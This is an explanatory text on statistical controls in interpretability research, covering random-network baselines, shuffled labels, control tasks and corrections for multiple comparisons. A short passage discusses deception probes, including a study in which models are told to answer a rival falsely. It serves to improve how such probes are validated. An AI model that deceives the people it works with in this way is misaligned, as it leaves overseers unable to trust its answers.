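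The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 random starting directions is close enough to an arbitrary true feature to reach it. This rules out an exact match, but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to score well.

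The paper also tests stricter limits on how far the directions can move during training. If a direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its similarity to any direction perpendicular to that start can reach only about 0.31. The scores mostly held up, with causal editing falling from 0.728 to 0.681 and single-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637. In the fully frozen decoder, the directions cannot move at all, but they were drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they contain some information about the model from the start.

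The editing score also has a high floor. It averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance, and probes on its features did no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527. The measure barely distinguished a working SAE from a broken one at that layer, so a small gap there is little evidence about the quality of either.

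Probing with five features partly tests whether groups of SAE features carry meaning together, even if individual ones don't. In Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.03 to 0.05 in this test, which Korznikov and colleagues consider still too small to defend SAEs on these grounds. They add that researchers usually label and edit features one at a time, which only makes sense if individual features have meanings.

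#### Features with a known answer

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers formed by adding, on average, 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and the right target for how many should be active, then checked how many of the true directions it found.

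When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE found almost none of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only three directions with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

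A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. We can't infer from this result what share of a real model's features SAEs find, because real features are correlated and nobody knows how many there are. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

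### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Some methods start from a proposed algorithm and test whether a network implements it. This approach is called causal abstraction. Suppose the algorithm for the IOI task stores the position of the repeated name as a variable. The test works as follows:

1. Take two sentences. Run the algorithm on the first, but give the variable the value it has for the second, and note the answer.
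2. Run the network on both sentences and save the activations at some layer.
3. Apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that certain coordinates should represent the variable.
4. Replace those coordinates in the first sentence's activations with the ones from the second. Reverse the map and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

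Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs on which they agree. Researchers train the alignment map to maximise this accuracy, and usually restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used non-linear maps and reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised networks in a simple task about whether pairs of objects are equal. With randomly initialised Pythia models, they reached 100% on indirect object identification (IOI). They also aligned the IOI algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

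They prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. Two of the assumptions explain why. Input-injectivity means that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations still identify the input. Output-surjectivity means that, for each possible output, some setting of the activations produces it.

Together, these let the map identify the input from the activations, calculate the variable itself and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the reversed map can pick activations that make the network produce the required answer. The network only needs to preserve its input and be able to give every answer, and a random network can meet both requirements.

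The theorem and the experiments cover slightly different cases. Sutter and colleagues' formal definition requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs, and a random network generally doesn't agree with the IOI algorithm. The experiments are therefore separate evidence that a powerful map can produce a perfect score when the network has learned nothing.

The proof doesn't apply if the map must be linear, but researchers who impose this restriction may miss real mechanisms, since there is evidence that networks don't always store their variables linearly. Without the restriction, they can find any mechanism in any network. Even linear maps don't fully prevent false findings, since the earlier search with linear maps succeeded on a random network with an oversized hidden layer.

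Sutter and colleagues found one difference between trained and random models. As Pythia's training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score. We may therefore learn more about the network from the complexity of the map needed than from its accuracy, although there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

### Invented or inherited structure

These results could mean that the methods report structure that isn't there, in which case their explanations of trained networks deserve little trust. They could also mean that random networks contain simple structure carried over from the input, and that the methods correctly find it.

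The first reading is right for causal abstraction with unrestricted maps. If the same network aligns perfectly with every algorithm, even ones that contradict each other, the structure comes from the map and the alignment can't be evidence for any of them.

The second reading fits probes and SAEs much better. The noise control in Heap and colleagues' experiments is strong evidence for it. If SAEs and automatic descriptions could make any activations look meaningful, the control would have scored well too, but its scores stayed near chance. The place-name probes also support this reading, because they predicted the coordinates from the embeddings alone.

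Simple algebra also explains why random layers preserve this kind of structure. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions are now the columns of WD, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still look for them.

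Real layers aren't purely linear, and Heap and colleagues found signs that they may create sparse structure. They passed unstructured random numbers through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on the output. To reach the same accuracy, these SAEs needed only slightly more activity than SAEs trained on the MLP's output for inputs with real features. Some of the sparsity in a random transformer may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text or training. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each source contributes to their main result.

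An explanation can identify real structure and still be wrong. Guided backpropagation finds real edges in a photograph, but those edges don't explain the classifier. Likewise, a random network's feature for "Stark" is real, but training didn't produce it. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs are a different case because they ran on trained models, which contain learned structure. A random direction can overlap with that structure and match a concept fairly well, particularly when researchers choose the best of 73,728. Such a match is evidence about the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the feature is a unit the model uses.

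The two readings have different remedies. If a method can produce structure that isn't there, researchers have to limit its flexibility or measure how much of the result comes from it. If the structure comes from the input, they can subtract the random network's score and report what training added. They can also choose targets that are hard to predict from the tokens alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends adding a probing task of this kind, where a random network would pass on little information about the target and a high score would be much harder to explain without learning.

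## Shuffled labels and control tasks

Instead of randomising the network, researchers can leave it alone and scramble the labels. The word "shuffling" covers three operations that test different things:

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays the same | What a high score after shuffling means |
|---|---|---|
| The labels given to a probe | The network and its activations | The probe, or a mistake in the experiment, can produce the score even if activations and labels are unrelated |
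| The labels used to train the network itself | The architecture and the inputs | The explanation doesn't depend on how the network learned to relate inputs to labels |
| The descriptions of features | The features and the passages that activate them | The scoring method accepts descriptions of other features |

Adebayo and colleagues retrained networks on shuffled labels to test saliency maps. Shuffling a probe's labels or a set of descriptions takes much less compute, because the network doesn't have to be retrained.

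### A permutation test on ten sentences

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron encodes tense and records its activation on five past-tense and five present-tense sentences. From the lowest activation to the highest, the labels are:

present, present, present, present, past, past, present, past, past, past.

The probe chooses a cut-off and which side of it to call "past". The best cut-off comes after the fourth sentence and gets nine of the ten right. A permutation test measures how often the probe would do this well if the neuron had nothing to do with tense:

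1. Keep the activations and hand out the ten labels again. There are 252 ways to do this, all equally likely under the null hypothesis.
2. Retrain the probe for each arrangement, so that it again chooses the best cut-off and direction.
3. Count the arrangements in which the retrained probe gets at least nine right. There are 20, including the real one.
4. Divide by the total, which gives p = 20/252, or about 0.079.

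The result is not significant at the 0.05 threshold. If the researcher had kept the original cut-off and only compared its predictions with the shuffled labels, six arrangements would have reached nine, giving p = 0.024. That comparison is unfair because the original cut-off was chosen to fit the real labels, so a new cut-off should be chosen to fit each shuffled set.

Real studies test the probe on sentences it was not trained on, so fitting noise raises its score less, but they still need to retrain it for each shuffle. As with null models, they also need to repeat any other choice that used the labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, picks the best layer again for every shuffle. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), repeating the choice of model for each shuffle raised the 95th percentile of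 the null scores from 0.676 to 0.715. A score of 0.70 would pass only the lower threshold, although 23 shuffles are too few to place either threshold precisely.

With hundreds of sentences, there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw some at random and add one to both counts, as in the Monte Carlo test. Retraining can be fast for a linear regression probe, because its predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

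*PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reproducing published AI models, advises looking for an error such as data leakage (information about the test examples getting into training) if the probe still beats chance on shuffled labels. If the probe falls to chance, this shows only that the activations and the real labels are related. The randomised BERT models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would probably pass this test, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between words like "terrible" and negative reviews. A stricter control has to use labels that the probe can still predict from the words.

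### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a control for ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and compared them with probes trained on a control task:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
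2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "verb", it is a verb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and measure its accuracy on other sentences.

The tags are arbitrary, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

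They compared a linear probe with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, using about 40,000 training sentences. A harder task was to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In its control version, each word always points to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For this task, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words.

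| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

A one-layer MLP probe on ELMo tags parts of speech slightly more accurately than a linear probe (97.3% against 97.2%), but it is less selective because it also scores far higher on the control task, where the tags are arbitrary (92.8% against 71.2%). Its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that it extracts more grammar from ELMo, since it is also better at memorising meaningless tags.

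The dependency results are harder to judge. The one-layer MLP beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some information about sentence structure, so a researcher might reasonably choose the MLP despite its lower selectivity.

Smaller probes were often more selective, with little loss of accuracy on the linguistic task. Cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6%, while its part-of-speech accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to regularize probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

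Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because word identity is easier to read from it. The probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network built on ELMo's word embeddings, only 0.3 points below the second layer, but its selectivity there was 20.6, which is 10.8 points lower.

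### The dispute over probe capacity

A control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise, not how much it memorised on the real task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, even though knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large.

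Their argument treats probing as measuring information. H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The information that the activations carry about the tag is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe's expected loss, in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. In English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's loss on BERT was 0.23 bits, which gives an estimated lower bound of 3.38 bits.

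The same mathematics implies that BERT's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then measure a property of English, not of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, though they don't offer a way to measure this. But if the goal is to study ease of extraction, the probe's size matters after all.

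They also propose a different baseline, which replaces BERT's activations with a single fixed embedding for each word. In English, this raised the loss from 0.23 to 0.39 bits, so BERT's use of context had reduced the loss by 0.16 bits. BERT did better than the fixed embeddings in only five of eleven languages. BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fixed embeddings, so the other six results reflect how hard it is to train a good probe on limited data.

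Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do measure ease of extraction. They calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version works as follows:

1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of examples without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Train a probe on these examples and use it to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
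3. Retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next portion, and continue to the end.

The total is small if the probe learns the rule from a few examples, but large if it has to memorise a tag for every word, even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels given the representations, on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, a two-layer MLP was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, and ranking them by description length gave it in none. The gap in description length was wider on the first layer above the embeddings, where the control labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones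 96.

Description length is a better measure than accuracy when two tasks or two networks give similar accuracies, but it still depends on the probe's type and training. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends considering accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can easily get a misleadingly good score on either one alone.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The ELMo results support the paper's objection, since the same linear probe memorised more easily from some layers than from others.

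### Information the task does not need

A network may not use a property even if that property is easy to extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They limited one training set to the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task.

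They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one architecture, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary pairs. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so memorised words can't explain this result, and a control task would not have revealed a problem.

Most of the information apparently came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the same architecture started from random embeddings, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In experiments with artificial data, probes could recover a property from the networks with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the networks' task.

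### When examples share templates

A permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every shuffled arrangement is as likely as the real one. This assumption fails when examples come in groups. Hewitt and Liang's control task preserves one kind of group by giving all occurrences of a word the same tag. If they had shuffled every occurrence separately, the probe would have had no word-to-tag mapping to memorise, and the control would have been far too easy to beat.

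Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using 1,000 statements from 20 templates, 50 from each. Ten templates produce only true statements and ten only false ones. The researcher splits the statements at random, so every template appears in the training set. The probe can then reach 100% test accuracy by recognising templates, even if the network doesn't represent truth.

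Shuffling the labels of single statements gives each template a mixture of "true" and "false". The probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, and the researcher gets the lowest possible p-value for a truth representation that doesn't exist. If the researcher shuffles the labels of whole templates instead, all 50 statements in a template still share a label. The probe then memorises the new labels and reaches 100% again, so p = 1.

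Keeping whole templates out of training prevents this memorisation, but shuffling labels statement by statement can still give a misleading p-value. Chance accuracy on 1,000 independent statements has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the probe gets all the statements from a template right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only 20 examples, one per template, and the standard deviation is about 11 points. An accuracy of 60% is then less than one standard deviation above chance, rather than more than six.

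The remedy is to shuffle labels between whole groups. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested models of brain recordings this way, shuffling diagnoses among participants. A probe trained to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people had an AUROC of 0.860. With shuffled diagnoses, the mean was 0.507 (standard deviation 0.114), and p was 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles. A probe trained to separate Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia had a p of 0.099, even though its AUROC of 0.670 was well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

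Labels can also vary within a group. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) probes how language models represent diagnostic evidence, using examples that each belong to a scenario and have one of four labels. Each shuffle randomly renames the four labels within each scenario, so examples in a scenario that had the same label still do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies labels that change from position to position in a sequence, and swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On one task, the control probes scored about 0.177, the same as predicting from position alone, while the real probes scored at least 0.938.

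A test that permutes labels across groups needs enough groups to produce a small p-value. With six templates, three true and three false, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so p can't be lower than 0.05 however many statements each template produces.

### Recent probes, including truth and deception

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for parts of speech using Hewitt and Liang's method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But the review describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and omits that each word keeps the same label wherever it appears, which makes the control demanding.

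*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe predicts whether an activation from the model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position can't distinguish successes from failures. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

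Many other studies only shuffle individual labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to classify the evidence available for an answer into three types. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.33 with shuffled ones. Leakage or overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy with real labels, but the probes could still be detecting wording typical of each type of evidence.

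*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether four models' answers to medical questions were correct. The probes had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 across layers with shuffled labels. However, the best layer with shuffled labels reached up to 0.622, and a researcher who reports the best real layer should compare it with the best shuffled one. The paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure", but this control can't establish that. If the models tend to fail on certain topics, a probe that detects topics would also drop to chance after shuffling.

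Shuffling labels would not reveal whether a truth probe has learned the answer that the task prescribes instead of the true answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the task tells a model to give the true answer to an ally and the opposite answer to a rival. Researchers often train truth probes only on cases where the model should be honest. The true and prescribed answers are identical in those cases, so researchers can't tell which one the probe has learned. In the deceptive cases the two answers are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for the true answer has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed one. Other probes could still recover the truth from the same activations, so researchers can't conclude from the low AUROC that the model stops representing the truth when it deceives. Researchers can avoid this problem by training on cases where the two answers differ.

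*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses a text-only classifier as a control, which tests whether deception can be detected from the words alone. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.999, which was 0.442 higher than the text-only classifier's. This gap is better evidence than a drop to chance after shuffling the labels, because the text-only classifier can use any link between particular words and deception. But the classifier can't detect subtler cues in the text, such as word order, that the activations may carry.

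### Shuffled feature descriptions

For automatic descriptions of SAE features, the corresponding control is to give each feature another feature's description. If the score stays high, the scoring method can't tell whether a description fits. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared their scores with random descriptions and with a random SAE, whose 131,072 feature directions they drew at random and never trained. In the detection test, a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate it. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both. The table shows median scores for Gemma 2 9B:

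| What the descriptions were for | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random descriptions) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of the random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active at each token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features of a trained SAE | 0.76 | 0.74 |

They also scored descriptions of what the model writes when researchers amplify a feature. For the random baseline here, they shuffled the descriptions among features. The trained SAE's scores again differed significantly from those of both baselines.

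Paulo and colleagues applied an untrained SAE to a trained network, while Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on each random network and found scores similar to those for trained networks. This difference in controls could explain why their results seem to conflict. Together, the results suggest that a good score depends more on training the SAE than on training the network it describes.

Random descriptions are an easy baseline to beat because most pairs of features have nothing in common, so a description of web addresses will fail for a feature about football. Swapping descriptions between features with similar directions would be a harder test, for the same reason that shuffling labels within a position is a harder one than shuffling them everywhere. Paulo and colleagues suggest a related test, using passages that activate similar features as counterexamples. They cite earlier work in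 which a significant fraction of descriptions did not distinguish between similar features.

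## Correcting for many comparisons

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon to show what happens when researchers run thousands of tests without correcting for the number of tests. They showed it photographs for 10 seconds at a time, with 12 seconds of rest in between. For each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides space, they tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

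When there is nothing to find, 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001 produce about eight false positives on average. Sixteen isn't very surprising either, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to cluster. When the researchers used methods that correct for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

In a later journal article about the salmon, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had made such a correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 studies (74%) had, and in four other journals the share was between 60% and 75%. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected. Many of the others relied on a stricter fixed threshold, such as 0.001, and ignored small clusters. Bennett and colleagues argue that the same threshold can't be right for both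 15,000 and 45,000 voxels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake on a language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and tested the main directions of variation at each layer for a correlation with sentiment. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found several correlations significant at p < 0.05, which they don't expect to survive a correction. They call this the easy case. A correction would not help with harder cases, such as the BERT sentiment probes that beat guessing but not the randomised models.

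### How false positives add up

Suppose a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.05, and none of them matters. The expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%. Testing the 131,072 features of a large sparse autoencoder at the same threshold would produce about 6,554 false positives on average if none of the features mattered. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce the average to 0.14 for the heads, which is fairly safe, but it would still leave 131 for the features, too many for the threshold to be useful.

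Tests on a network are rarely independent, because heads feed into each other and researchers usually test them on the same prompts. Dependence doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it changes how much that number varies between studies. If all 144 heads always gave identical results, a study would have 144 false positives 5% of the time and none otherwise, which still averages 7.2.

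The number of comparisons to correct for is the number of tests the researcher ran, including any the paper doesn't describe. Testing 144 heads at five token positions makes 720 tests, even if the paper discusses only three heads.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads and a target of 5%, each head has to reach p ≤ 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The correction works because the probability of at least one false positive can't be more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which here is 144 × 0.05/144 = 0.05. That bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

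Statisticians often call Bonferroni conservative, meaning that it misses more real effects than it needs to. But *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that independence alone barely loosens the threshold. If the 144 tests were independent, the exact threshold would be 1 − 0.95^(1/144), or 0.000356, compared with 0.000347 under Bonferroni. The threshold can be much more lenient only when false positives tend to occur together, as they do in neighbouring voxels.

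Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate without assuming independence, and it never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni. The researcher sorts the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. The researcher rejects each null hypothesis in turn and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

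The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls it as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the threshold (i/m) × 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result and all those ranked before it positive.

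Here are the three methods applied to ten components:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
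| 7 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Components that pass | 6 (uncorrected) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Bonferroni and Holm give the same results here, but they can differ. If the third p-value had been 0.006, it would have been significant under Holm, whose threshold is 0.0063, but not under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.005. With Benjamini–Hochberg, a p-value above its own threshold can still be significant. If the fourth had been 0.0205, just above its threshold of 0.020, it would still have been significant because the fifth is below its own threshold.

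The Benjamini–Hochberg method's guarantee holds when the p-values of components with no effect are independent, and also under some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli published a stricter version in 2001 that holds under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only two of the ten components would then pass, the same as with Bonferroni.

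### Screening and final claims

A screening study produces a list of components to examine further. A few false positives waste some time, but a missed component may never be looked at again, so controlling the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. If 1,000 SAE features pass at a false discovery rate of 5%, the researcher should expect up to about 50 of them to be false positives and plan the follow-up tests accordingly.

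Readers will build on a final claim about one component, such as that head 9.9 copies names, so they need to know how likely the search was to produce any false result. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits that probability. A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the list as a whole, not to each component on it. Components that barely passed are usually more doubtful than those at the top.

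When a researcher controls the false discovery rate, whether a component passes also depends on what else is in the set. Suppose the researcher adds ten components already known to be important, with p-values close to zero, to the ten in the table. There are now 20 tests, and the component with p = 0.04 moves from rank 6 to rank 16. Its threshold rises from 0.030 to (16/20) × 0.05 = 0.04, so it passes, although its p-value has not changed. With Bonferroni, adding components always makes the threshold stricter.

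Corrections make real effects harder to detect. If a head's true effect is three standard errors above zero, a single one-sided test at 0.05 would detect it 91% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, this falls to about 35%. Bennett and colleagues suspect that researchers skip corrections to avoid losing results this way.

That excuse is weaker in interpretability than in brain imaging, because another thousand prompts cost much less than another hour in a scanner. Doubling the number of prompts would raise the chance of detecting that head from 35% to about 80%. When an effect is consistent, even a very large search needs little extra data. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference on all n sentences, the p-value is 1/2ⁿ. Ten sentences are too few for a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads, but 12 are enough, and 22 are enough for 131,072 features.

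### Comparing with the largest null score

Combining Bonferroni with a Monte Carlo test can require many null runs, because the lowest p-value that B runs can give is 1/(B + 1). At a significance level of 0.05, correcting for 144 heads requires p ≤ 1/2,880, so the researcher needs at least 2,879 null runs. Correcting for 131,072 features requires at least 2,621,439.

A cheaper method compares every component with the largest score in each null run:

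1. Run the method on the real network and record a score for each of the 144 heads.
2. Run the method on a null model, score all 144 heads, and keep only the largest score.
3. Repeat this for B null models.
4. For each real head, calculate p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as high as the head's score)/(B + 1).

Suppose the researcher uses 99 null models, and the five highest maxima are 0.61, 0.55, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.47. A real head that scores 0.58 is below only one of them, so its p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. A head that scores 0.50 is below three, so its p-value is 0.04. A head that scores 0.45 is below at least five, so its p-value is at least 0.06 and it fails, even if its own scores in the null runs never exceeded 0.2. In at least five of those runs, some other head scored above 0.45 by chance, and the researcher would have reported that head instead.

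These p-values are already corrected. If no head matters, a false positive occurs only when the largest real score passes the threshold set by the null maxima, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In principle, 19 null runs are enough to reach p = 0.05, however many components the researcher tests. The method also adapts to dependence between heads, because the null maxima, and therefore the threshold, are lower when heads tend to score high together than when they are independent.

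This method can miss small but reliable effects when a few noisy heads produce most of the null maxima. Researchers can reduce this problem by rescaling the scores, for example by dividing each head's score by its spread across the null runs.

Null runs for ablation may not require rerunning the network. If a head is irrelevant and ablating it is equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference, the sign of each change is arbitrary. The researcher can measure the changes once, choose sentences by coin toss, reverse the sign of every head's change on those sentences, and recalculate each head's average. The signs must be reversed for all heads together to preserve the correlations between their effects.

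### Choosing and testing on the same data

A correction limits false positives, but it doesn't make the measured effects accurate. Bennett and colleagues distinguish the multiple comparisons problem from another problem in brain imaging, which Vul and colleagues and Kriegeskorte and colleagues had criticised in two other papers from 2009. Researchers selected voxels that correlated strongly with some trait, then used the same data to report the strength of that correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this circular analysis, or "double dipping". Voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their correlation, so the reported correlation was too high.

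The same thing can happen with a circuit. Suppose none of 144 heads matters, and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The ten heads with the largest measured effects will average about 0.19 logits. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is only about 0.03, so a researcher who tests the ten heads as a group on the same sentences would find an effect about six standard errors above zero. On new sentences, the average effect would be about zero. The need for a correction is easy to miss because the researcher ran only one test on the group.

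Estimates of real effects are inflated too. If a head's true effect is 0.2 logits and the standard error is again 0.1, its measured effect has to be at least about 0.34 logits to pass a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. This would happen about 8% of the time, and the reported effect would then be at least 70% too large.

The remedy is to choose components on one set of data and test them on another. Selection can then be lenient, since the final test only has to correct for the chosen components. With ten chosen heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.00035. As with probes, the two sets should not share templates.

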